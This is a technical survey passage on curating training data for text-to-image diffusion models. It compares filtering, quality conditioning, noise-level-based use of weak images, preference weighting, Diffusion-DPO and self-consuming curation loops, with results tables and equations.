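### One team's taste or an average?

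Fine-tuning on excellent images requires someone to decide what counts as excellent. The usual approach combines many people's opinions, but Krea argued against this when it developed FLUX.1 Krea with Black Forest Labs. Krea (2025) released the model openly on July 31, 2025, and Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* describes it as "opinionated".

Krea wanted to avoid the "AI look", with its waxy skin, blurred backgrounds and oversaturated colours. In an account quoted in *the rise of opinionated models* (2025), Krea complains that LAION's predictor favours pictures of women, blurred backgrounds, soft textures and bright images. Krea considers such predictors useful for removing bad images but not for finding excellent ones. The Alchemist experiments support Krea's concern about blurred backgrounds. Startsev and colleagues found that images with blurred backgrounds made training more stable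 but the resulting model worse, so they excluded those with too much blur.

Krea considers large and diverse data helpful for goals with a correct answer, such as text, anatomy and agreement with the prompt. For an image's look, which is a matter of taste, it argues that mixing different people's preferences is harmful. Its example is one user who loves high-fashion photography and another who prefers minimalist drawings. A model could learn either taste well from that person's choices, but training it on both users' choices produces a preference too weak to satisfy either of them.

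The harm this does probably depends on how a builder combines the tastes. Divisive pictures get lower average ratings, so selecting images by average rating would tend to leave out both users' favourites and fill the fine-tuning set with bland pictures. But if the builder includes each user's favourites, a diffusion model should learn to make both fashion photographs and drawings, because it imitates the distribution of its training images. The results might be inconsistent when a prompt names no style, but they need not be bland. Krea's argument is therefore stronger against averaged ratings than against varied fine-tuning sets.

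*Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model* (2025), a summary of Krea's account, reports that fewer than a million excellent images were enough for the stages after pre-training. More data made training more stable and reduced bias, but careful selection mattered most. Krea also wanted a base model that produced varied images and had not yet been steered towards a particular look. According to *FLUX 1 Krea*, another summary, many open models were already too heavily fine-tuned to serve as a starting point, so Krea turned to Black Forest Labs. This fits the suggestion that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large gained defects because its makers had already fine-tuned it.

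The evidence for Krea's approach comes mostly from Krea's own experience. *The rise of opinionated models* compares FLUX.1 Krea with OpenAI's image generator and rates Krea's pictures higher, though OpenAI's followed the wording of at least one prompt more closely. This comparison is weak evidence because it used only three prompts and one judge.

For its next model, Krea 2, the company no longer relies on a single look. Lee and colleagues fine-tune separate copies of the model on small, hand-picked sets of images, each for one visual domain, and then merge the copies' weights into one general model. They report that the quality of these sets matters far more than their size once there are enough images, but they do not say how many are enough. Merging helps less towards the end of training, because by then the changes that improve one copy begin to conflict with those that improve another.

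## Can poorly rated images be used instead of thrown away?

Poorly rated images can improve a model if the training method keeps the model from imitating their flaws. One method is quality conditioning, which gives the model each image's quality scores as an extra input during training, so that a user can later ask for high quality. Another uses poorly rated images only at noise levels where their flaws don't show. In published tests, both have worked better than discarding these images, but those tests used at most about 110 million images, far fewer than the billions that large developers collect.

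### Telling the model how good each image is

In ordinary training, a network given a noisy picture captioned "a lighthouse" averages over sharp and blurred photographs of lighthouses. If it is also given a sharpness score, it averages only over photographs with similar scores. It then learns $p(x|y,s)$, the distribution of images for a caption $y$ and a set of scores $s$, instead of $p(x|y)$.

In *LACON* (short for "labeling and conditioning"), Liang and colleagues trained on all 110 million of their images, including the poorly rated ones, and gave the network the five scores they had used to filter images for their other models. Because the network uses the same weights for images of every quality, it can learn the shape of a rare butterfly from blurred photographs and what a sharp photograph looks like from photographs of other subjects.

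Each score first has to become a vector, a list of numbers that the network can process. For the aesthetic score, the team placed ten anchors along the scale, at 0.5, 1.5 and so on up to 9.5. Each anchor $p_i$ has its own vector $c_i$, which the network learns during training. An image with score $s$ gets a blend of these vectors:

$$w_i = \frac{\exp\!\big(-(s-p_i)^2/2\sigma^2\big)}{\sum_j \exp\!\big(-(s-p_j)^2/2\sigma^2\big)}, \qquad z = \sum_i w_i\,c_i$$

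Here $w_i$ is the weight of anchor $i$, $\sigma$ is half the distance between neighbouring anchors, and $z$ is the resulting vector. A score of 5.0 takes about 49% of its vector from the anchor at 4.5, 49% from the one at 5.5, and 1% from each of the next two. Similar scores therefore get similar vectors. With separate bins instead, scores of 4.99 and 5.01 could have received unrelated vectors.

The network processes the five vectors together with the tokens of the noisy image. To make a picture, the user chooses the scores, such as a high aesthetic score and high sharpness.

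### How much conditioning helped

The table compares models with the same 1.6-billion-parameter network and the same number of training steps. The filtered model is the best one from the team's filtering experiments.

| Training and generation | GenEval | DPG | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best filtered subset (65%) | 68.0 | 76.1 | 13.1 |
| All images, no scores | 67.0 | 75.4 | 13.5 |
| All images, no scores, negative prompt | 67.1 | 75.5 | 13.5 |
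| All images with scores, standard mode | 70.9 | 77.3 | 12.0 |
| All images with scores, costlier mode | 71.6 | 78.1 | 11.2 |

The 2.9-point lead over the filtered model on GenEval is a little over twice the estimated standard error of such a difference. In the standard mode, conditioning also beat filtering on a smaller diffusion network and two networks that build a picture piece by piece, by 1.6, 2.4 and 3.3 points, so the advantage is probably real.

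It is less clear that the poorly rated images caused the better FID. The conditioned model had both more training images than the filtered one and the scores as an extra input. Liang and colleagues did not separate these effects by training a model on the 65% subset with scores. If that model had also reached about 71, the improvement would have come from the scores, and the other 35% of the images would have added little. FID may also have improved partly because asking for a high aesthetic score made the output look more like the Midjourney reference pictures.

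A negative prompt lists things the model should avoid, and guidance steers the picture away from them. The team tried "low aesthetic score, ugly, bad composition, watermark, logo" on the model trained without scores, and it made almost no difference. GPT-4o had written the training captions, and descriptions of a picture's contents probably seldom call it ugly, so the model had little chance to learn what ugly pictures look like. The scores supply that information. They also let the team control a known flaw, blank borders, which appeared at a low entropy setting and were suppressed at a high one.

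The costlier mode applies guidance to every score separately:

$$v = v_{\text{base}} + \omega_c\,(v_{\text{text}} - v_{\text{base}}) + \sum_{k=1}^{5} \omega_k\,(v_k - v_{\text{text}})$$

Here $v_{\text{base}}$ is the network's prediction without the caption, $v_{\text{text}}$ is its prediction with the caption, and $v_k$ is its prediction with the caption and with score $k$ raised to the desired level. The weights $\omega$ set how strongly each difference counts. This requires seven predictions per step, compared with two in the standard mode, so generating a picture takes about three and a half times as much computation. The extra 0.7 points on GenEval could easily be chance, though DPG and FID also improved.

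How the scores were encoded mattered less than whether the model received them. Liang and colleagues tried three simpler encodings, including separate bins, and the resulting models scored between 69.5 and 70.4 on GenEval, all above the filtered model.

### From quality tags to seven scores

Quality tags are an older and simpler form of conditioning. Builders of anime-style models often add words such as "masterpiece" or "low quality" to a picture's caption, depending on how users of an image site rated it. People can then type "masterpiece" in their prompts to the model. The network needs no changes because the rating is part of the text. Captions made from tags are common in this field. *Illustrious* (Park, Koh and colleagues, 2024), for example, describes an anime model trained on both tags and ordinary sentences.

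*Don't drop your samples! Coherence-aware training benefits Conditional diffusion* (2024) gave the network a numerical score, rather than words, to indicate how well each image matched its caption or label. The network learned to rely less on the caption when the score was low. Developers could therefore keep badly captioned images without teaching the model that their captions were accurate.

Several of the same researchers later extended the method to seven scores at once. Dufour, Degeorge and colleagues (2025), in *MIRO*, scored 16 million images for visual appeal, human preference, agreement with the caption and scientific accuracy, using several programs for some of these. They trained small models, with 0.36 billion parameters, on different combinations of scores and then asked each model for the highest values:

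| Scores used in training | GenEval | Aesthetic score of the output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52 | 5.18 |
| Aesthetic score only | 33 | 6.65 |
| All seven | 57 | 6.28 |
| All except the aesthetic score | 63 | 5.05 |

The model conditioned only on the aesthetic score produced the images with the highest aesthetic scores, but it often failed to draw what the prompt asked for. Even with a single object, it succeeded 74% of the time, compared with 94% for the model without scores. The guidance method may partly explain this. In *MIRO*, guidance steers away from a low-scoring version of the same prompt and towards a high-scoring one. If the only score is aesthetic, guidance makes images more beautiful but doesn't make them match the prompt better.

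Conditioning lets the user change this balance after training. In another experiment, half the captions were detailed machine-written descriptions. The model trained with all seven scores reached 68 on GenEval with every score set to the maximum, compared with 57 for a model trained on the same captions without scores. Lowering only the requested aesthetic score to 0.625 of the maximum raised GenEval to 75 and reduced the output's aesthetic score from 6.28 to 5.24. A builder who had instead filtered the images too strictly for beauty would have had to train a new model to change the balance.

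Dufour and colleagues also report that conditioning made the model reach the baseline's final aesthetic score 19 times faster. This mostly shows that the model responds to the score it was given, since the same program scored both the training images and the output. The speedup was 3.3 times on ImageReward, which also takes the prompt into account but was itself one of the seven scores used for conditioning.

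The method may also work when added late in training. A model trained for 450,000 steps without scores and then 50,000 with them reached 56 on GenEval, almost the same as the 57 reached by a model trained with scores throughout.

These experiments give little evidence about truly poor images, because part of the collection came from LAION images that had already passed an aesthetic threshold of 6. The team also did not compare its models with one trained on a filtered subset.

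### Why heavy noise hides a blurred photograph

Quality conditioning trains on every image at every noise level. *Ambient Diffusion Omni* (Daras, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a low-quality image only at the noise levels where it does little harm.

In natural images, broad shapes vary much more than fine details. Random noise is equally strong at every scale, so it hides the details first. A blurred photograph has lost only its details, so with enough noise added, it is almost indistinguishable from the sharp version with the same amount of noise. At those noise levels, the network has to work out what is in the picture and where, which it can learn equally well from either version.

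Daras and colleagues measured how much noise this takes by training a separate program to tell sharp images from blurred ones after adding noise to both. With little noise, it recognised nearly all the blurred images. With more noise, its estimated probability that a blurred image was sharp rose towards 50%, a pure guess. The team counted the noise as sufficient once this probability reached 45%. For one type of blur, that happened when the noise had a standard deviation of 1.64 on the scale of the image's pixel values. In the mixing formula $x_t = (1-t)x + t\varepsilon$, the same ratio of noise to image occurs at about $t = 0.62$.

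The training program adds this minimum amount of noise to the weak image and then uses the result only at higher noise levels. It can't compare the network's prediction with a clean image, because it doesn't have one. It uses this loss instead:

$$\big\|\,\alpha\,h_\theta(x_t,t) + (1-\alpha)\,x_t - x_{\min}\,\big\|^2, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\sigma_t^2-\sigma_{\min}^2}{\sigma_t^2}$$

Here $x_{\min}$ is the weak image with the minimum noise $\sigma_{\min}$, $x_t$ is the same image at a higher noise level $\sigma_t$, and $h_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the clean image. If the estimate is right, blending it with $x_t$ in these proportions gives the best prediction of $x_{\min}$. The network can therefore learn to estimate clean images without having the blurred original as its target.

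Filtering is an extreme case of this method. It treats the images it keeps as perfect, with a minimum noise level of zero, so the network trains on them at every level, and it gives the rest an infinite minimum, so the network never trains on them.

### Borrowing fur from cats

At very low noise levels, the network mainly has to restore fine texture, and a small patch around each point usually contains enough information to do this. An image can therefore be useful for training at these levels if its patches look right, even if the whole picture is unsuitable.

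Daras and colleagues tested this on animal photographs. A model trained on a tenth of about 5,200 dog photographs had an FID of 12.08. Adding cat photographs at low noise levels improved it to 8.92, because many small patches of cat fur look like dog fur. The team had to choose the range of noise levels carefully, since using the cat photographs only at noise levels up to 0.025 gave an FID of 12.07, almost the same as without them.

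An image with good patches but a weak overall look can be used for training at high and low noise levels, but not in between. At intermediate levels, the noise isn't strong enough to hide the flaws, and the network needs more context than a small patch provides.

### When biased data beats scarce data

Using weak images involves a trade-off. More images reduce the random error that comes from learning from a small sample, but weak images bias the result, because they differ from the images that the model is supposed to learn. Daras and colleagues proved that noise shrinks this bias. If $p$ is the distribution of good images and $q$ that of weak ones, then

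$$d(p_\sigma, q_\sigma) \le \frac{D}{2\sigma}\,d(p,q)$$

Here $d$ is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The subscript $\sigma$ means the images have noise of strength $\sigma$, and $D$ is the largest possible distance between two images.

Suppose $D$ is 1, the distributions of good and weak images are 0.5 apart, and 90% of the images are weak. Without noise, the mixture is 0.45 away from the distribution of good images. At a noise level of 2, it is at most about 0.11 away. If there are few good images, using them alone could easily produce a random error larger than 0.11. If there are plenty, the error may be smaller, and the weak images are then better left out.

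The proofs give only upper limits on the errors, and the team has not shown that these limits are close to the actual errors. The proofs explain why the method can work, but anyone training a model still needs experiments to choose the noise level.

### Tests on blurred, mixed and AI-generated images

The clearest test used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs. Daras and colleagues left 10% of the images sharp and blurred the rest. A model trained only on the sharp images had an FID of 8.79. The other models also used the blurred ones:

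| Strength of the blur | FID, all images treated alike | FID, blurred images only under heavy noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.47 | 2.44 |
| 0.8 | 28.26 | 6.00 |
| 1.0 | 45.32 | 6.16 |

Strongly blurred images ruined the model when the team treated them like the others, but improved it when the team used them only in training steps with heavy noise. With the lightest blur, using the images in almost any way was much better than discarding them. Removing slightly soft photographs can therefore harm a model more than training on them, at least when so few sharp ones remain.

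ImageNet contains flaws that nobody added on purpose. The team rated its images with an automatic quality score, then treated the top 10% as good and the rest as weak to varying degrees. For the largest model, FID against photographs not used in training improved from 2.73 to 2.53 when the method also used patches. The new model's picture scored higher on the same quality score in 52% of comparisons. Both improvements are small, perhaps because most ImageNet photographs are good enough to use normally.

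The team trained a text-to-image model with 1.1 billion parameters on four collections with about 38 million images in total. Of these images, 28% came from DiffusionDB, a collection of pictures from older AI generators, with many visible errors. Using the DiffusionDB images only at noise levels of 2 or more improved FID on everyday photographs from 12.37 to 10.61. GenEval rose from 0.44 to 0.47, mostly because the model did better on prompts with two objects.

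The team also compared this with training on all the images and then fine-tuning on the best ones. Fine-tuning gave a slightly better FID, 10.27, but less varied pictures. The fine-tuned model had a Vendi score, which estimates how many different pictures a set contains, of 3.22, while the new one scored 3.65, or 13% higher. This is some of the more direct evidence that a final stage of training on selected images reduces variety.

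Leaving DiffusionDB out seems to have been worse than either way of using it. In *Ambient Dataloops*, Rodriguez-Munoz, Daspit and colleagues (2026) list an FID of 13.03 for what appears to be a model trained without it. They also used the model from the earlier paper to partially clean the DiffusionDB pictures, halved the pictures' minimum noise level and trained again. FID improved further, to 10.06, while GenEval stayed at 0.47. In tests on small images, too much cleaning made the results worse because the model started learning from its own mistakes.

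### Flaws that noise can't hide

The method works best for blur, compression and other faults in fine detail. Colour shifts, low contrast, fog and missing areas change the broad shapes of a picture, so they remain visible under much heavier noise. Noise heavy enough to hide them also hides most of what a model could learn from the picture.

This limits the method's usefulness for images with low aesthetic scores. A photograph may score badly because of poor composition or flat lighting, which are also properties of the whole picture. The network determines composition at high noise levels, the same levels at which the method uses weak images. A dull but sharp snapshot is therefore harder for the method to use than a beautiful but blurred portrait, and quality conditioning is probably better suited to the snapshot.

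*SFBD-OMNI* (2025) also objects that heavy noise can erase useful details along with the flaws. Its method adds no extra noise to the weak images, and the paper reports a much lower FID on blurred ones.

### Can slightly wrong captions help?

Some images get low scores because their captions don't match them. In *Slight Corruption in Pre-training Data Makes Better Diffusion Models*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained over 50 models to measure the harm done by wrong captions and labels. They gave some ImageNet photographs random category labels and swapped captions between images in a set of about 3 million captioned web pictures.

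Models trained with up to 7.5% wrong labels or captions made better and more varied images than models trained with none. With more errors, almost all the measures got worse again. The researchers suggest that a few errors keep the model from fitting its training images too closely.

The benefit of wrong captions isn't a good reason to leave them in a collection, because Chen and colleagues got the same benefit more reliably by leaving the captions unchanged and adding a little random noise to the vectors that represent them. This improved FID from 9.44 to 6.91 for one ImageNet model, and from 19.85 to 17.93 for a model trained on the web pictures.

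The errors in the main experiments were also random, whereas real errors often follow a pattern, like the miscounting that models pick up from captioning programs. The benefit may also fade in larger collections. In the researchers' simplified mathematical model, doubling the number of images per category reduces the largest gain guaranteed by the proof by about three quarters.

### Costs, and images that still have to go

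Both approaches still need quality scores, which usually come from the same programs that builders use for filtering. If an aesthetic scorer gives higher scores to sunsets and portraits, asking for a high score will favour those subjects too. *Don't drop your samples!* warns that unreliable scores can bias a model in this way. Unlike filtering, though, both approaches keep the lower-scored images in the training set, so a user can get results closer to them by asking for a lower score.

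Scoring also takes computing power. For the 16 million images in *MIRO*, the seven scores took 369 hours on a high-end processor, a quarter of the computing time in the paper's breakdown. One program that answers questions about the picture took most of that time, and without it scoring took 131 hours. Writing new captions took more than twice as long as scoring.

Some images must be removed whatever their quality. Possessing images of child sexual abuse is a crime in most countries, even if they are labelled. Labels also don't solve the problem of private or copyrighted pictures, because the model still learns from them. Duplicates need removing too, because labels don't stop the model from copying them. Conditioning can even make some unwanted output easier to request. For example, users can prompt a model trained on images with watermark scores to produce watermarks.

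Whether to keep weak images depends most on how many good ones a builder has. Rodriguez-Munoz and colleagues argue that filtering is better when computing power is the limit, because each training step is then better used on a good image. Weak images become valuable when data is the limit, which can be true of a rare subject even in a large collection. For example, where a strict filter would pass only one of 110 fish pictures, conditioning lets the model learn from all of them.

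## Is it better to weight images by preference than to filter them?

One clear advantage of weighting over filtering is that images with low ratings still contribute to training. This advantage shrinks as the weights get steeper, and it can disappear if a builder applies them repeatedly. Methods that also learn from the images people rejected can do better still, particularly when the model is already about as good as its training images. Most of the evidence comes from fine-tuning, so it is less clear how weighting would work in pre-training.

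### Filtering as a crude set of weights

Normally every training image counts equally. A builder can change this by multiplying the error on each image by a weight $w(x)$. Drawing images with larger weights more often has the same effect on average. Fan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Online Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning of Flow Matching with Wasserstein Regularization*, prove that a network that minimises the weighted loss perfectly learns the distribution

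$$q(x) = \frac{w(x)\,p(x)}{Z}$$

Here $p$ is the distribution of the original images, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. A filter gives a weight of 1 to every image that passes and 0 to every image that fails. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, describe both these weights and a smoother kind, which leads to

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

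where $r(x)$ is the image's rating, $\beta$ sets how gently the weighting acts, and $\propto$ means "proportional to". Only differences between ratings matter. At $\beta = 1$, an image rated one point higher than another gets 2.7 times the weight.

Suppose a collection contains three styles, which people rate 6, 5 and 4:

| Training set | Share of the style rated 6 | Share of the style rated 5 | Share of the style rated 4 |
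|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Weighted, β = 10 | 53% | 29% | 18% |
| Weighted, β = 1 | 78% | 17% | 4% |
| Weighted, β = 0.5 | 92% | 7% | 1% |
| Filtered, minimum rating 5 | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0% |
| Filtered, minimum rating 6 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Even the steep weighting at $\beta = 0.5$ keeps a little of the lowest-rated style, which both filters remove completely. But weighting can also keep less of a style than filtering does. At $\beta = 1$, it cuts the share of the middle style from 30% to 17%, while the milder filter raises it to 37.5%.

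Exponential weights also magnify errors in the ratings. If a scorer rates an ordinary picture three points too high, the picture counts about 20 times as much as it should at $\beta = 1$, whereas a filter would count it at most once. Many of the highest scores from LAION's predictor are probably too high, so a builder who relies on it should use weights that rise slowly with the score.

The effect of weighting compounds when it is repeated. Applying the $\beta = 1$ weights twice multiplies each image's probability by $e^{r}$ twice, which is the same as applying the $\beta = 0.5$ weights once. After four rounds, the top style makes up 98.9% of the collection and the bottom one about 0.01%. Filtering also compounds if the rule is something like "keep the top half", because the threshold rises each time, but not if the threshold is fixed, because every image that passed the first time passes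 again.

### What people's choices record

A top-rated set records only that each image scored well, whereas a record of someone choosing between two images can also include the rejected image, the prompt and who made the choice. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) collected such choices through a web application for making images. A user types a prompt, sees two images, and picks one or declares a tie. The application then replaces the rejected image with a new one, and the user chooses again. The images came from Stable Diffusion 2.1, versions of SDXL, and Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5.

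The team recruited users through social media and didn't pay them, so they were judging pictures they wanted. The team required a Google or Discord account and banned people who made choices unreasonably fast. By the time of the paper, 6,394 users had made 968,965 choices. Researchers mostly use the second version of the dataset. *SePPO* (Zhang, Lan and colleagues, 2024) removed the ties, about 12% of the pairs, which left 851,293 pairs for 58,960 prompts. *FestDPO* (2026) still uses this version.

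Kirstain and colleagues trained a reward model, PickScore, on the first version and tested it on 500 choices it hadn't trained on. PickScore scored 70.5%, people scored 68.0%, and LAION's aesthetic predictor scored 56.8%. Random guessing would also score 56.8%, because the marking scheme gives partial credit for ties. The people tested were friends and colleagues of the researchers and didn't know what the original user had in mind. Other people probably can't see some of the reasons someone chooses a picture, so even a very good scorer would often be wrong.

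The user identities make it possible to learn individual tastes. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) fits a separate reward to each of the 631 users who made the most choices, then tests it on 50 more pairs from that user. A single top-rated set averages these users' tastes together, which Krea objected to.

One choice between two images can also reflect several judgements. *Aesthetic Post-Training Diffusion Models from Generic Preferences with Step-by-step Preference Optimization* (Liang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) shows two pictures for the prompt "A cat jumps on a dog". People prefer the one with the better layout, although its details are worse and the cat's leg melts into the dog. A model trained on this pair may learn the bad details along with the good layout.

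To fix this, the team compares pictures that differ only in detail. At each noise-removal step, the model makes several slightly different continuations of the same half-finished picture, and a scorer picks the best and worst. Training SDXL this way raised the average aesthetic score from 5.95 to 6.36, while ordinary training on pairs raised it only to 6.02. The team says the method does little to make pictures match their prompts better.

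### Learning from winners, or from winners and losers

The simplest way to use such data is to fine-tune on the winning pictures and ignore the rest. This is also filtering, but within each prompt. A threshold on aesthetic scores might remove every picture of a murky deep-sea fish, whereas this method keeps the better picture in each pair. However, it gives the network no information about what was wrong with the losing picture.

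Pair-based training uses both pictures. Its usual goal is a model that earns high ratings without moving too far from where it started:

$$\max_{p_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\,[r(x)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model before fine-tuning, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the new distribution is from the old one. The best solution is $p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$, scaled so that the probabilities add up to one. This is the same weighting formula, applied to the images the model already generates.

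Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims for this solution without a separate reward model. The version for image models, Diffusion-DPO, adds noise to both pictures and measures how much the network's error on each has changed:

$$\Delta(x) = \|v_\theta(x_t,t,y)-(\varepsilon-x)\|^2 - \|v_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t,t,y)-(\varepsilon-x)\|^2$$

A negative $\Delta$ means that the network now predicts that picture better than the frozen copy does. For a winner $x_w$ and a loser $x_l$, the loss is

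$$L = -\log \frac{1}{1+e^{-c\,[\Delta(x_l)-\Delta(x_w)]}}$$

where $c$ is a positive constant. This is the paired-comparison formula behind most reward models, with changes in error in place of ratings. The loss falls when the network improves more on the winner than on the loser. It can also fall when the network gets worse at both, provided it gets worse at the loser faster.

Training on pairs of preferred and rejected images largely cancels out whatever the two images share. If an old generator gave both images the same waxy skin, a model trained only on the preferred image learns to produce waxy skin. A model trained on the pair learns little about the skin, because both images have it.

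### How the two compare

Kang, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models*, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Pick-a-Pic with several methods. The table shows how often each of five automatic scorers rated the fine-tuned model's picture above the original model's, as a percentage:

| Method | PickScore | HPSv2 | CLIP | LAION aesthetic | ImageReward | Average |
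|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winners only | 80.0 | 84.2 | 59.3 | 82.4 | 78.0 | 76.8 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 80.4 | 72.0 | 61.0 | 64.4 | 69.2 | 69.4 |
| Diffusion-KTO | 75.2 | 83.4 | 58.5 | 78.7 | 75.1 | 74.2 |
| DSPO | 81.4 | 84.5 | 60.3 | 79.5 | 78.9 | 76.9 |
| Diffusion-DPO with the team's changes | 90.0 | 83.8 | 64.6 | 78.0 | 77.8 | 78.8 |

(Diffusion-KTO learns from single images marked as liked or disliked. DSPO is another way of training on preferences.)

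Winners-only training beat standard Diffusion-DPO by 7.4 points on average, and by about the same margin on two other sets of prompts. Earlier studies had made winners-only training look weaker than it is because their fine-tuning baselines also included the losing images, as Kang and colleagues note.

Automatic scorers, rather than people, judged these pictures. PickScore was trained on an earlier version of the same choices the models trained on, and LAION's predictor did no better than chance at predicting those choices. Without LAION's scores, the lead of winners-only training shrinks from 7.4 points to 4.7. A model can also win such comparisons by making pictures with features that the scorers overrate.

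The team also tested whether the models had learned the preferences themselves. For 5,000 pairs, the researchers counted how often the fine-tuned network's error had improved more on the winner than on the loser. This happened for 50.7% of pairs with winners-only training, 51.3% with DSPO and 48.3% with the publicly released Diffusion-DPO model. All three results are close to the 50% expected from guessing, so the methods improved the pictures even though the models learned almost nothing about which of two pictures a person would prefer.

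Kang and colleagues raised this figure to 60.1% with two changes to Diffusion-DPO. They regularly replaced the frozen copy with the current model, stopping once the model had moved a certain distance from the original. They also put more emphasis on high noise levels, where the layout forms. In theory, replacing the frozen copy starts a new round of weighting, much like lowering $\beta$. But cutting $\beta$ to a fifth instead hardly changed the average win rate, so the formula is only a rough guide to what happens in training.

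With these changes, pair-based training overtook winners-only training on all three prompt sets, by 0.3 to 5.9 points. The losing images therefore seem to contain useful information, though standard Diffusion-DPO made little use of it.

### When the winners are no better than the model

The ranking changes with a stronger starting model. Peng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SUDO*, compared the two methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and on SDXL. Averaged over the same five types of scorer, the win rates against the original model were:

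| Method | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| Winners only | 77% | 37% |
| Diffusion-DPO | 65% | 66% |

Training only on the winning images made SDXL worse. Peng and colleagues attribute this to the Pick-a-Pic images, which come from SDXL and weaker models. The winners are much better than Stable Diffusion 1.5's images but not clearly better than SDXL's own, so imitating them lowers SDXL's quality. Pair-based training only requires the winner to be better than the loser. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because the team used publicly released Diffusion-DPO models but trained the winners-only models itself, with much smaller batches for SDXL than for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

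*SePPO* supports this explanation. Zhang and colleagues also found that winners-only training beat Diffusion-DPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Their method compares a training image with a picture from an earlier version of the model. When they chose the training images at random from winners and losers, it did about as well as winners-only training. Much of the benefit to Stable Diffusion 1.5 may therefore have come from training on pictures by newer generators, whether or not people preferred those pictures.

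The losing image doesn't need to be chosen by a person either. Peng and colleagues paired each winner with a random picture from the dataset. On SDXL, their model had an average win rate of 69%, slightly above Diffusion-DPO's. A random picture shows the wrong content, so these pairs probably teach the model mainly to match the prompt. A losing image helps only if it differs from the winner in a way the model needs to learn. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, using a blurred copy of the winner as the loser gave worse results than training on winners alone.

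The same reasoning applies to any hand-picked set. A collection of excellent photographs can improve a weak model and harm a strong one, which may partly explain why Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large produced more defects after fine-tuning on Alchemist.

### Letting a reward model set the weights

Reinforcement learning needs prompts but no collected images. The model makes several pictures for a prompt, a reward model scores them, and training makes pictures like the high-scoring ones more likely. The simplest form trains the model on its own pictures, with weights that grow exponentially with the score. Black and colleagues got better results by treating each noise-removal step as a decision and adjusting every decision according to the final picture's score. One of their rewards was LAION's aesthetic predictor.

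Xue, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Advantage Weighted Matching*, show that this method is closely related to ordinary diffusion training in which each picture has the weight

$$A(x) = r(x) - b$$

Here $b$ is a baseline, such as the average score for the prompt. In the three-style example, the average rating is 5.3, so the weights are +0.7, −0.3 and −1.3. Negative weights push the network away from the worst pictures during training, whereas exponential weights are always positive, so the network still learns to imitate those pictures a little.

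A negative weight rewards the network for making its error ever larger, so the method needs some limit. Black and colleagues restrict how much each update can change the model.

Xue and colleagues found that the older method adds unnecessary noise to the training signal. Their version uses the ordinary loss with signed weights, and on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium it reached a similar PickScore with about a thirty-fifth of the computing power. It also scored 0.98 on GenEval, compared with 0.95 for the older method. GenEval provided the reward in that experiment, so the result shows how well the method optimises a score but is weak evidence of other abilities.

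Rejected pictures are especially useful when the model has just made them, because they show its current mistakes. Those in Pick-a-Pic show the mistakes of generators from 2023. But a reward model can be wrong about pictures unlike those it learned from, and training pushes the image model toward whatever the reward model scores highly, which can also make its pictures less varied.

### When users pick the next training set

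Developers can weight images by preference without intending to. For example, the public dataset JourneyDB contains only Midjourney images that users chose to enlarge, so a model trained on them learns from those users' choices even if its developers never collect ratings.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out what happens if this continues. In their mathematical model, a user sees $K$ pictures and picks one, with probability proportional to $e^{r}$. The next model trains only on the picks, and the process repeats. With $K = 2$, one round changes the shares in the three-style example from 50, 30 and 20% to 64.5, 25.8 and 9.6%. As $K$ grows, the result of one round approaches the $\beta = 1$ weighting, and $t$ rounds become equivalent to $\beta = 1/t$.

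Ferbach and colleagues proved that each round raises the average of $e^{r}$ by at least a certain amount:

$$\mathbb{E}_{t+1}[e^{r}] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{t}[e^{r}] + \frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}_t[e^{r}]}{e^{r_*}}$$

Here $r_*$ is the highest rating the first model can reach, and $\mathrm{Var}_t$ measures how much $e^{r}$ varies between pictures in round $t$. The guaranteed gain is large when some pictures are much better liked than others. Each round reduces this variation, until only top-rated pictures remain. Very different pictures can all remain, in their original proportions, if they tie for the top rating, but a picture rated even slightly higher than the rest eventually replaces them.

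The team tested this with a model trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of images. A program stood in for the users by scoring the pictures. When it gave aeroplanes higher scores, they dominated the generated images within ten rounds. In a second test, it gave higher scores to pictures that an image classifier could identify with confidence, whatever their class. The proportions of the classes still became increasingly unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. Repeated selection can therefore amplify a bias even when nobody designed it into the score.

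Real users may also come to like what they keep seeing. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, added this to the model by letting tastes drift towards the latest pictures. The outcome then depends on which pictures users prefer at the start. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, when simulated users initially preferred aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When they initially preferred cats, cats came to dominate.

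### How many real images it takes

Real images, added afresh in every round, prevent this collapse. If $\eta$ is the share of user-picked pictures in the training set, the next model learns

$$p_{t+1}(x) = (1-\eta)\,p_{\mathrm{real}}(x) + \eta\,p_t(x)\,H_t(x)$$

where $H_t(x)$ is the factor by which users' choices raise or lower a picture's probability. Take the three-style example with $\beta = 1$ weighting in every round and half real images. The shares settle at about 69, 20 and 11%. Without real images, they would move towards 100, 0 and 0%.

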